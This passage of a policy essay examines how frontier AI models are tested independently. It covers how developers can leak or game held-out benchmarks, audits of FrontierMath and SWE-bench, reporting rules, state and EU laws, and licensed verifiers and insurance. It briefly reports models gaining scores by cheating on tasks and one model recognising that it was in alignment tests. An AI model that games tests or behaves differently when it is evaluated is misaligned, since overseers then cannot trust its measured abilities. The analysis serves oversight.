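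Human comparison data is expensive because skilled people have to spend hours on the same tasks as the models. METR's "time horizon" depends on such data because it is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. METR provides the analysis code and raw data with *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so outsiders can check the calculations. But METR has limited capacity and measures some models late or not at all. Measuring models is also getting harder, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

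### The life of a held-out test

A held-out test stops developers from training their models on the questions only if the questions stay secret from the first draft to the last use. A developer can regain influence over the test at any stage in that process.

| Stage | How a developer can regain influence | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Pay for the test or employ its writers | Independent funding and disclosure of writers' interests |
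| Keeping | Own the questions or see the answers | A keeper with no stake in any developer |
| Running | Record the questions, or submit a different model | No stored queries, and a check that the tested and released models match |
| Scoring | Supply the grading model or dispute only bad results | An independent scorer and the same appeal rules for everyone |
| Retiring | Declare the test faulty when its results become inconvenient | Conditions for retirement that the keeper sets in advance |

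A recent example is DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions with both peaceful and harmful uses. Scale AI built it with a US government centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. A Scale executive said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, learning the test without gaining the general ability. Scale found that models usually answered questions even when they identified a possible harmful use.

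The government, a partner in the test, has no product to sell, but Scale has commercial ties to AI developers. It supplies them with training data, and Meta bought a 49% stake in it in 2025. These ties don't show that anyone has misused DualChem, but an organization with them would still need a strict barrier between the staff who hold the test questions and those who serve developers.

Running the test is the hardest stage to secure. If the keeper sends the questions to the developer's servers, the developer could record them. OpenAI has let some testers use its models without the company retaining their data, but a tester usually has to trust such a promise. The developer could instead send the keeper the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), which protects the questions but creates a risk that someone steals the model.

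A third option is for both sides to load encrypted material into a secure computing environment that neither can look inside. The system runs the test and releases only the agreed results. This is technically difficult for a very large model, especially one that needs tools or internet access. The developer could also load a weaker version of the model, so the environment should produce a digital fingerprint of the weights to compare with the model that goes on sale.

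Scoring is simple when each question has one checkable answer. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, models submit their answers as code and get one point or none, according to Our World in Data. Tests of dangerous advice usually need a person or another AI model to judge the replies.

Even a secret test becomes less reliable the more it is used. Suppose a keeper has 600 questions and draws 200 at random for each test, and a developer secretly records them. The developer will have a third of the questions after one test, about 56% after two and 87% after five. The keeper must continue writing new questions, but that can change what the test measures. METR acknowledged this effect in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), when it updated its tasks without rigid selection criteria. Running the old and new questions on the same models would show how much of a change in scores came from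 the test.

### Inspect, AILuminate and testing between companies

The UK AI Security Institute uses government money to develop Inspect, free software for running tests. A tester supplies the tasks, a method for the model to attempt them and a way to score the results. Inspect then runs the model and records what happened. Anyone can examine the code, and a second team can repeat a test with the same settings. Inspect sets no pass mark and leaves the choice of test to the user, so a developer could use it to run a very weak test.

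Shared software also lets one user's fixes help everyone else. While running a coding test, CAIS, a non-profit, found faults in a similar program called Harbor and contributed the fixes. As CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains, the non-profit also reproduced the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4.

AILuminate shares the questions and the grading scale as well. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium whose members include Google and Meta, runs this safety test for chatbots. The first full version, from December 2024, has about 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard. Half of the prompts are for practice, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for official tests. Several AI models judge the replies, and each chatbot receives one of five grades from "poor" to "excellent".

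Most of the grades depend on how a chatbot compares with a reference based on existing models. This is close to a shared acceptance threshold, but existing models may be less safe than the public would want. Membership fees help fund MLCommons, and staff from member companies work on its tests. Rival companies have a reason to stop each other from biasing the questions in their own favour, but they have less reason to oppose a standard that is easy for all of them to meet.

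In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. They relaxed some safeguards for the tests and published the results in August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely than its own models to cooperate with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes.

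Each company chose its tests and paid for its own work, and no outside body supervised them. A rival has the skill and computing power to test a frontier model and little reason to judge it too favorably. But a rival may exaggerate a fault, or be lenient in the hope of similar treatment. The models were already on sale, so the exercise could not show whether either company would delay a launch because of a competitor's findings.

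### Rules for reporting a test

A shared reporting format makes it harder to describe a weak test as a strong one. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes results from different assessors hard to compare. Replicating a test can require an almost identical model, the exact prompts and the original scoring rules, and small differences in any of them can change the result.

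OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that every report state which of three claims the test supports: that a model can do something, that a safeguard resists attack, or that one model outperforms another. To find out what a model can do, testers should use the best scaffold a capable user might have. To compare models, they should use the same tasks, scoring and budget for each, with scaffolds fixed in advance. Reports should also give the number of attempts, the cost, and the checks for cheating, refusals and faulty tasks.

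These details can change the conclusion. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after people removed the successes that came from cheating. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed signs that it had identified the situation as an alignment test. The scores alone would make a reader too confident that the model doesn't hide its abilities.

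OpenAI wrote this guidance for tests of its own products, and hopes it will inform national and international standards. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least one baseline with Codex, its coding tool. This is a useful minimum for testing OpenAI's models, because it helps prevent weak elicitation. OpenAI also suggests using the open-source version of Codex as a common scaffold for comparing different companies' models, but that choice might favour models that OpenAI trained to work with it. An independent standards body could keep most of the advice and choose the common scaffold itself.

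A good reporting format is no use if the developer can block the report. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required testers to get its written approval before publishing. They also made an unreleased model's outputs and the terms of the contract confidential. OpenAI says that it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy and that payment never depends on the results.

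METR had better terms when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states at the start that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A table lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Under this rule, readers know what is missing, but they still don't have enough evidence to check the conclusion themselves.

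The AI Evaluator Forum's broader standard, AEF-1, calls for evaluators to have adequate access, computing power and time, and to control their methods and how they present their results (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*). Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's fear of losing future access. Stricter wording could close the gaps in the employment check but could not remove that fear.

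### How sharing can shorten a delay

Sharing a test spreads its fixed cost over more models. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose five developers each release four models a year. Writing a good test costs $6 million, collecting human comparison data costs $4 million, and running the test costs $200,000 per model.

| | Five separate tests | One shared test |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and human data | $50 million | $10 million |
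| Running the test on 20 models | $4 million | $4 million |
| Total | $54 million | $14 million |
| Cost per model | $2.7 million | $0.7 million |

Saving $2 million per model could matter a great deal to a small company, but a large developer gains more from saving time. In the earlier example, a few weeks' delay cost the developer $200 million. Suppose the delay was four weeks, of which contracts, security checks and technical setup took two and the test itself took two. If a standing agreement had already covered everything but the test, the delay would have lasted two weeks and cost about $100 million.

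The developer's acceptance threshold would then fall from 4% to 2%. If the chance of harm was 3%, the developer would release the model at once rather than wait four weeks, but it would wait two weeks. Sharing could therefore change the decision even though the developer still bore only 10% of the harm. The public's threshold would also halve, from 0.6% to 0.3%, so the developer would still accept 6.7 times as much risk as the public.

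This assumes that the shorter process finds just as many problems. If the developer also used the agreement to cut testing time, the delay and the protection would both shrink. The keeper should also count repeat attempts.

### OpenAI's stake in FrontierMath

A developer that pays for a test can gain access that its rivals lack. OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems from Epoch AI and owns them. Epoch AI confirmed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI was still preparing. Many of the contributing mathematicians did not know that an AI company was paying.

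Epoch AI could not reveal OpenAI's role without the company's permission. It asked before announcing the FrontierMath test in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3, which set a record on the test. Even then, Epoch AI did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the answers.

In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the FrontierMath material. One reader advised it to get that in writing. OpenAI staff denied using the problems to train o3 or guide its development. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test.

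There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders had no good way to check, and most did not know they had a reason to. A company can also benefit without training on the problems, by studying which kinds its model fails and working on those. Rivals could not do the same, because Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems.

Epoch AI responded by promising clearer disclosure and setting aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. OpenAI would still get the questions and could pay mathematicians to solve them. The sample is also so small that a model able to solve 25% of such problems would usually score between 13% and 37%. Only a large drop from its score on the other problems would therefore be convincing evidence of an unfair advantage.

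Epoch AI kept the right to test any company's models and publish the results. It had a practical reason to accept OpenAI's money, because hundreds of original problems at this level are expensive to produce. A common fund could pay for the next such test without giving one developer the answers.

### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

OpenAI has also judged the quality of tests that its models take. SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems from an older test and select 500. Developers across the industry then reported scores on it.

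In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop using SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 could not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws. Some had tests that rejected correct solutions for not using a function name that the instructions never mentioned.

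Those flawed problems make up about 16% of the full test. If the other problems were sound, a model that solved all of them but none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, so the test had little room left to measure real progress.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone. When OpenAI used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three could recall the original fix or specific wording for some problems.

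OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the test was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

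If that estimate is right, the sound tasks could account for at most about 70 points of the 80.3% score, so at least 10 points must have come from broken tasks. This can happen because some tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass, and a model may sometimes happen to meet a requirement that the instructions left out.

OpenAI had a stake in both audits because its models competed on these benchmarks and, it says, evaluation results inform its deployment decisions. The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that o3 often failed. This design is much better at finding tests that reject correct answers than tests that accept wrong ones. On a benchmark of dangerous abilities, an audit with the same design would mostly find errors that made a model look safer than it was.

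OpenAI behaved better than its position might suggest. It published evidence that its own model had seen answers, looked for weak tests in the second audit, and admitted that its recommendation had been wrong. A tested company often has the best evidence that a question is faulty, because it can compare thousands of attempts. It should be able to report the fault, but someone without a stake in the results should decide whether to remove the question, and should then rescore every model.

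### When everyone relies on the same test

A mistake in a shared test affects everyone who uses it. Developers that followed OpenAI's advice moved from one flawed coding test to another. CAIS reproduced OpenAI's scores on SWE-bench Pro. This is good evidence that OpenAI reported them accurately, but it could not reveal the broken tasks because both organisations used the same tasks.

A shared grading model can spread errors in the same way. Adan and colleagues report that when government AI safety institutes from several countries tested AI agents together in July 2025, their automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If a model gave harmful replies 4% of the time in every language, but the judge missed half of those in Kiswahili, ten laboratories using that judge would all report a Kiswahili rate of about 2%, and their agreement would look like strong confirmation.

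Several separate tests can reduce this danger. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls on developers to admit several evaluation organisations and let them report how their conclusions differ. But separate organisations may share blind spots. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that many of the Forum's twelve members have overlapping staff and rely on the same network of donors. For example, a METR board member was previously a founding adviser at Transluce.

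Members can share donors without running similar tests, and METR and Transluce may use quite different methods. Shared tools could matter more. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. Now suppose their common software hides the flaw from all of them 10% of the time. If each evaluator still has a 30% chance of missing it overall, the chance that all three miss it rises to about 11%. Adding more evaluators who use the same software could not bring that chance below 10%.

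The best things to share are therefore those outsiders can easily inspect, such as access terms, reporting formats and the software that records a test. Evaluators should use different questions, elicitation methods and grading models where they can. At least one team should also check important results without the shared software.

More tests will also produce more false alarms. If each of three independent tests wrongly fails a safe model 5% of the time, the model will fail at least one about 14% of the time. A majority vote would reduce false alarms, but it could overrule the only evaluator who had found a real danger. It would be better to give the other evaluators the failed test and find out why the results differed, although developers will want to avoid the delay.

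### Who can run an independent test

Using several evaluators is possible only if enough organisations can run a test without a developer's help. Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure (the computing power, data, funding and model access it needs). They studied 12 AI evaluation projects concerning Africa and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes.

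African teams led the design of eight of the projects. Only two of these, Sunbird AI's speech recognition work in Uganda and the South African SAfriSenti project, also controlled their infrastructure, and Adan and colleagues rated only these two as highly independent. Others relied on temporary computing credits, including one project with five short-term sources. The Masakhane team tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic using free credits from OpenAI, so it depended on one of the companies it was assessing.

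None of the projects that benchmarked models' abilities had documented access to a model before release. They could find a problem in an African language, but only after the developer had decided to release the model.

The joint government exercises were unequal too. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing for the July 2025 exercise and helped analyse the results, but there is no record that it ran a model itself. Its staff therefore helped decide what to test but may not have been able to repeat the test or investigate an odd result.

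Money explains only part of this, since Canada, a rich country, also has no documented role in running models. One study of fetal ultrasound scans from African hospitals needed only a single consumer graphics card, but researchers elsewhere designed it and analysed the results. Adan and colleagues relied on public documents, which may omit some work and cannot show whether Canada or Kenya chose its role. Their definition of independence also includes the ability to run and repeat tests, so some link between independence and control of infrastructure is true by definition.

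They recommend that each participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one part, including its scoring. Participants should also be able to publish separately and keep using the tools they helped build. Kenya could then rerun its fraud tasks on the next model without waiting for another country's institute to do it.

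## Who may set the threshold or stop a release under the law

An outside team with its own tests, computing power and access may find a serious danger in a model and still be unable to stop its release. Developers could grant that power by contract, but the agreements they signed in 2026 left the release decision with them. Without such a contract, the power has to come from the law. How much a law changes the release decision depends on who writes the acceptance threshold, who checks the model against it, and who can stop a release.

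### Checking compliance and judging strictness

A law can require a developer to hire an auditor and still let the developer set its own threshold. Suppose a developer's framework allows release if the safeguards block 90% of testers' attempts to get help with a weapon, and an auditor finds that they block 92%. The auditor will report that the developer followed its policy, even if most experts think anything below 99% is reckless. The auditor would need a standard written by someone other than the developer to object.

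Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first US law to require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they define their own capability thresholds. From January 2028, an auditor must report each year on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these duties and on how well its internal controls work. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The law does not require the auditor to assess whether the thresholds are strict enough.

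A compliance audit would have been useful when critics accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of breaking their own rules, because an auditor could have checked each company's interpretation of its rules against its internal records. But a company that expects an audit has a reason to write promises that are vague or easy to keep.

Fathom is a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification. Its Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, calls for "an independent crash test of the products themselves" instead of an audit of whether a company kept its word. Testing the product directly would catch a dangerous model even if its developer had followed every rule. The test would still need a pass mark, and if the developer set it, the independent tester would only measure the product against the developer's own standard.

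### What the rules in force allow

The table covers the main European and American rules, including some that have passed but do not yet apply.

| Rule | Status | Who writes the threshold | Who checks | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 | The developer, which must justify it | The developer and, with exceptions, external evaluators; the Commission can run its own tests | The developer; the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
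| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer | No independent check required | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026; state must set criteria by 2028 | Nobody; the state's criteria apply to verifiers, not models | A designated verifier, if a developer hires one | The developer |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026; registry due by 2029 | Nobody; its rules apply to auditors | A registered auditor, if there is an audit | The developer |
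| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | The developer | A state office oversees developers; no audit required | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | First duties in January 2027, audits from 2028 | The developer | An independent auditor, for compliance only | The developer, provided it has filed its paperwork |
| White House Accord | Signed September 2026; voluntary | The companies | Internal controls and an external auditor | The companies |

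The European rules go furthest. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. A developer can show that it meets this duty by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties apply either way.

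Under the Code, a developer sets its own risk acceptance criteria. It must define measurable tiers of risk, include at least one tier that its model has not reached, leave a safety margin and explain why the criteria are appropriate. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable by those criteria. It also has to defend the criteria to the EU's AI Office, which can ask why they are less strict than another company's.

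Appendix 3.5 of the Code also requires developers to use independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer can do without them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking every launch. However, a model can then reach the public with no outside test, and the developer decides how much uncertainty that adds.

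Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No other rule in the table lets a public body remove a model because it is too dangerous. But the Commission does not approve models in advance, so a developer has to defend a model only after releasing it.

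The American state laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a framework and report serious incidents. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature wrote that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law), developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years.

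The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban, and according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, it also omits the third-party audit found in earlier drafts. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. That office could make developers' duties more exact without a new statute.

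The Illinois bill has one real bar on deployment. Its engrossed text, which predates the governor's signature, prohibits a large developer from deploying a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement identifies the company and its contacts, so a developer could meet this condition even if its model were very dangerous.

Fines under these laws can be small compared with the cost of delay. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In the earlier example, a few weeks' delay would cost the developer $200 million, so the larger fine would be 1.5% of what it gained by going ahead. A European fine could be much larger, up to 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. Violating a state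 law could still cost a developer much more than the fine if the violation damaged the developer's reputation or helped a victim's lawsuit.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord has no legal penalties, and a signatory could leave it without breaking any law. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A board committee could stop a launch that the chief executive wanted, but its members would owe their duties to the company.

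### Government approval before release

Under most of these rules, a model goes on sale unless someone objects. If the law required approval before release, the model would stay off the market until an agency agreed, which would shift the burden of persuasion from the agency to the developer.

The legislature would define which models need approval and which harms count. An agency would set the acceptance threshold after consulting the people who would bear the risk as well as those who would benefit. The developer would file a safety case, name the exact version it wanted to sell, and give the agency access to it. Agency staff or contractors would repeat the most important tests, look for ways the model could cause harm that the developer had missed, and try to break the safeguards. The agency would approve the model, approve it with conditions, or refuse. After approving a model, it would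 monitor incidents, require a new application for major changes, and be able to suspend its approval.

In the United States, an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 set up only a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage.

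Anthropic's version gives the government the power to stop releases but not a duty to approve them, which matters most when the evidence is unclear. If testers run out of time and cannot say whether a model is dangerous, an agency that must prove an imminent risk has to let it through, while an agency that must approve the model can wait. Letting it through exposes the public to a possibly dangerous model, and waiting delays the release for the developer and its customers. Because tests are so often inconclusive, the burden of proof could decide more releases than the exact threshold does.

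Regulatory approval moves the conflict of interest but doesn't eliminate bias, because regulators have their own reasons to be too cautious. Approval also depends on the agency understanding what it approves. An agency with too few experts may have to let the developer do much of the checking.

### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can use it. The agency has long delegated part of that work to manufacturers' employees, who act on its behalf while the manufacturer pays them. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft certified in this way crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS received a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

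During development, Boeing increased how far the MCAS software could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail each time it activated, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA had not known enough about how MCAS worked to assess it independently. Documents the agency relied on did not fully reflect the change. An AI regulator would face the same danger if it tested a checkpoint and the developer then trained the model further.

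The FAA also had only about 45 staff overseeing Boeing, where about 1,500 employees carried out delegated work. The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General concluded in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure examined the pressures on Boeing employees who acted for the FAA in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of these employees who responded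 said they had experienced undue pressure. Boeing was trying to compete with a new Airbus model, and the committee found that its concern with cost and schedule had compromised safety.

Delegation was only part of the problem, because the FAA had the power to ground the aircraft after the first crash and did not use it. In its own analysis after that crash, the agency estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It still let the aircraft keep flying, with new warnings to pilots, while Boeing worked on a repair. The second crash came about three months after the analysis.

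Since Congress reformed the system in December 2020, the FAA must review and validate assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates decisions about critical design features. It also has more control over which employees do the delegated work, and the law protects those employees from interference by their managers. Under an equivalent arrangement for AI, the agency would control the threat model, the acceptance threshold and any late change to the model, while the developer's staff would run routine tests.

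The comparison fails in several ways. AI developers in the United States have more freedom than Boeing did, because Boeing needed a certificate and had to meet detailed design standards. Aviation regulators can learn from decades of crashes and near misses, but there are no comparable records of AI disasters. The 737 MAX took about five years to develop and certify, but a leading AI model may be overtaken within weeks, so an AI agency would be under even more pressure to delegate. Regulators could ground every 737 MAX, whereas nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. American airlines also became much safer over decades in which the FAA delegated a great deal of work, so although the two crashes show how delegation can fail, they don't show that it usually does.

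### Competing licensed verifiers

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems or developers. Supporters think IVOs could hire experts and update their methods faster than an agency. In Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, then licenses several IVOs, which develop their own ways to test for those outcomes. Developers choose an IVO, and those that pass receive a certificate that may attract customers or offer some protection in court. The government can withdraw an IVO's licence if its work is poor.

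Under California's new law, a state agency will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), but no developer has to use one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A developer may pay its IVO at market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result. If someone later sues the developer, an audit done to the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The final definition of an audit covers only compliance with state law. An earlier version of the bill would also have covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard," according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

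A companion law, AB 1405, makes auditors register with the state and lets the state remove those that break its rules. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have extended this ban until 12 months after the audit. Connecticut instead has a pilot scheme for up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose approval can help a company defend itself in court.

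The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed by a federally licensed IVO every six months. That schedule is poorly suited to release decisions, because at the recent pace three or four new models could take the lead between assessments.

These proposals differ on who would write the standard. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three federal plans. Anthropic's proposal and a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation set the safety outcomes. OpenAI's proposal would have it set only the audit method. Fathom prefers outcomes because they "fix what 'safe enough' means". It has a stake in the success of the IVO model, but its point follows from the difference between complying with a threshold and having a strict one. If the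 government standardises only the method, developers can keep their own thresholds.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the law and AI research institute LawAI, objects that under most of these plans the developer would select and pay its IVO. LawAI thinks this gives IVOs a reason to be lenient. Competition for developers' business could make the problem worse, because developers may prefer the IVO with the easiest test. A developer that could quietly approach several IVOs would gain the same advantage as one that repeats a test until its model passes. A licensing body could prevent this by recording every application and telling the next IVO about any earlier refusal.

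A government could also assign IVOs to developers itself, which would keep the IVOs' expertise and remove most of the competition to win business by being lenient. But there may not be enough IVOs. Latham & Watkins warn that financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge that the Illinois law requires, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. Kalkar and colleagues add that many evaluators share professional networks and ideas about risk with developers' staff, so even unpaid evaluators may overlook the same things the staff do.

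Kalkar and colleagues would also bar IVOs from choosing which risks justify regulation. Each finding would apply only to one version of a model in one setting, so a developer could not use one certificate for a whole family of models. A public statement would list what the IVO had not tested.

### Compulsory liability insurance

LawAI proposes that developers buy liability insurance instead of a certificate from an independent verification organization (IVO). An IVO that approves a dangerous model may lose its reputation, but an insurer would have to pay for the damage. The Great American AI Act would widen this difference by protecting IVOs from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct.

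Under a compulsory insurance scheme, insurers would in effect set an acceptance threshold through their prices. The law would make developers liable for certain harms and set a minimum amount of cover. Before a release, the developer would ask insurers for a quote. Insurers would examine the model and its safeguards, then set a premium and conditions, such as continuous monitoring or a limit on who could use the model. A developer that could not find cover could not release the model, and one that faced a high premium might wait until better safeguards lowered it.

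In the invented example from earlier, a developer gains $200 million by releasing a model now, with a 2% chance of causing a $50 billion harm that waiting would prevent. An insurer covering the whole loss would have to charge at least $1 billion for that extra risk, so the developer would wait. Full cover would have the same effect as making the developer bear the whole loss itself, so the developer would be slightly too cautious.

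Suppose the law required only $5 billion of cover and nobody paid for losses above that. The extra premium at 2% would be about $100 million, so the developer would release. Its threshold would be 4%, the same as when it bore 10% of the loss without insurance. With insurance, victims would be more certain to receive the $5 billion, but a cap that low would not bring the developer's threshold closer to the public's.

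Insurers may not be willing to cover much more. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press, which cites the Financial Times. Another insurer, Mosaic, said AI was too much of a "black box". A catastrophe would be much harder to price than the ordinary business losses these policies mostly concern, for which insurers can at least expect many small claims.

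If experts put the chance of the $50 billion harm between 0.2% and 5%, the fair premium would lie between $100 million and $2.5 billion. A developer would naturally accept the lowest quote, which would often come from the insurer that had most underestimated the risk. Insurers would be slow to discover such a mistake, because even if a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, they have a 90% chance of collecting premiums for ten years without a claim. Managers whose bonuses depend on annual profits could earn a lot from an underpriced policy in that time.

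Cyber insurance gives further reason for doubt. LawAI explains that companies often concealed attacks, so insurers lacked the data to price them, and that the threats kept changing. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify whether customers had the controls they claimed. An insurer that can't verify controls can charge for risk but can do little to reduce it. The new reporting laws may help with AI, but the engrossed Illinois text exempts incident reports from public disclosure. It provides only for anonymised, combined information in annual reports from 2029, which may be too general for an insurer to use.

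Insurers have reasons to make their customers safer. LawAI points to car insurers, which have funded safety training, monitored drivers and paid for research on better headlights. These investments produced predictable savings across many accidents. An insurer that covers a handful of developers against one rare disaster cannot expect the same steady return. It must also hold more capital because its losses are very uneven, which makes each dollar of cover more expensive.

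An insurer can go bankrupt too, so an insurer with $10 billion in capital would have no more reason to worry about losses beyond $10 billion than a developer with the same capital. Regulators could require insurers to hold more capital, or insurers could share the risk among themselves.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds as another source of money. Investors would receive high interest but lose their money if a defined disaster occurred. The money would be set aside in advance, so it would be available when victims needed it. However, investors who each held a small share would have less reason than a single insurer to inspect the developer. Someone would also have to define the disaster precisely enough to know when the bond should pay.

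Insurance cannot compensate people for a disaster that kills most of them or destroys the courts and insurers. It also does not help victims who cannot prove that a model caused their loss. It is more promising for checking large harms that insurers can pay for, such as a cyberattack that damages thousands of businesses, than for making the final decision on the worst ones.

### Objections to a legal veto

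The most practical objection to any of these designs is that governments lack the people to run them, because AI companies can pay far more than a public agency. An understaffed agency may end up like the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. But the UK's AI Security Institute broke an OpenAI model's safeguards in six hours, so a government can recruit capable testers. Illinois and New York will charge large developers to help fund oversight.

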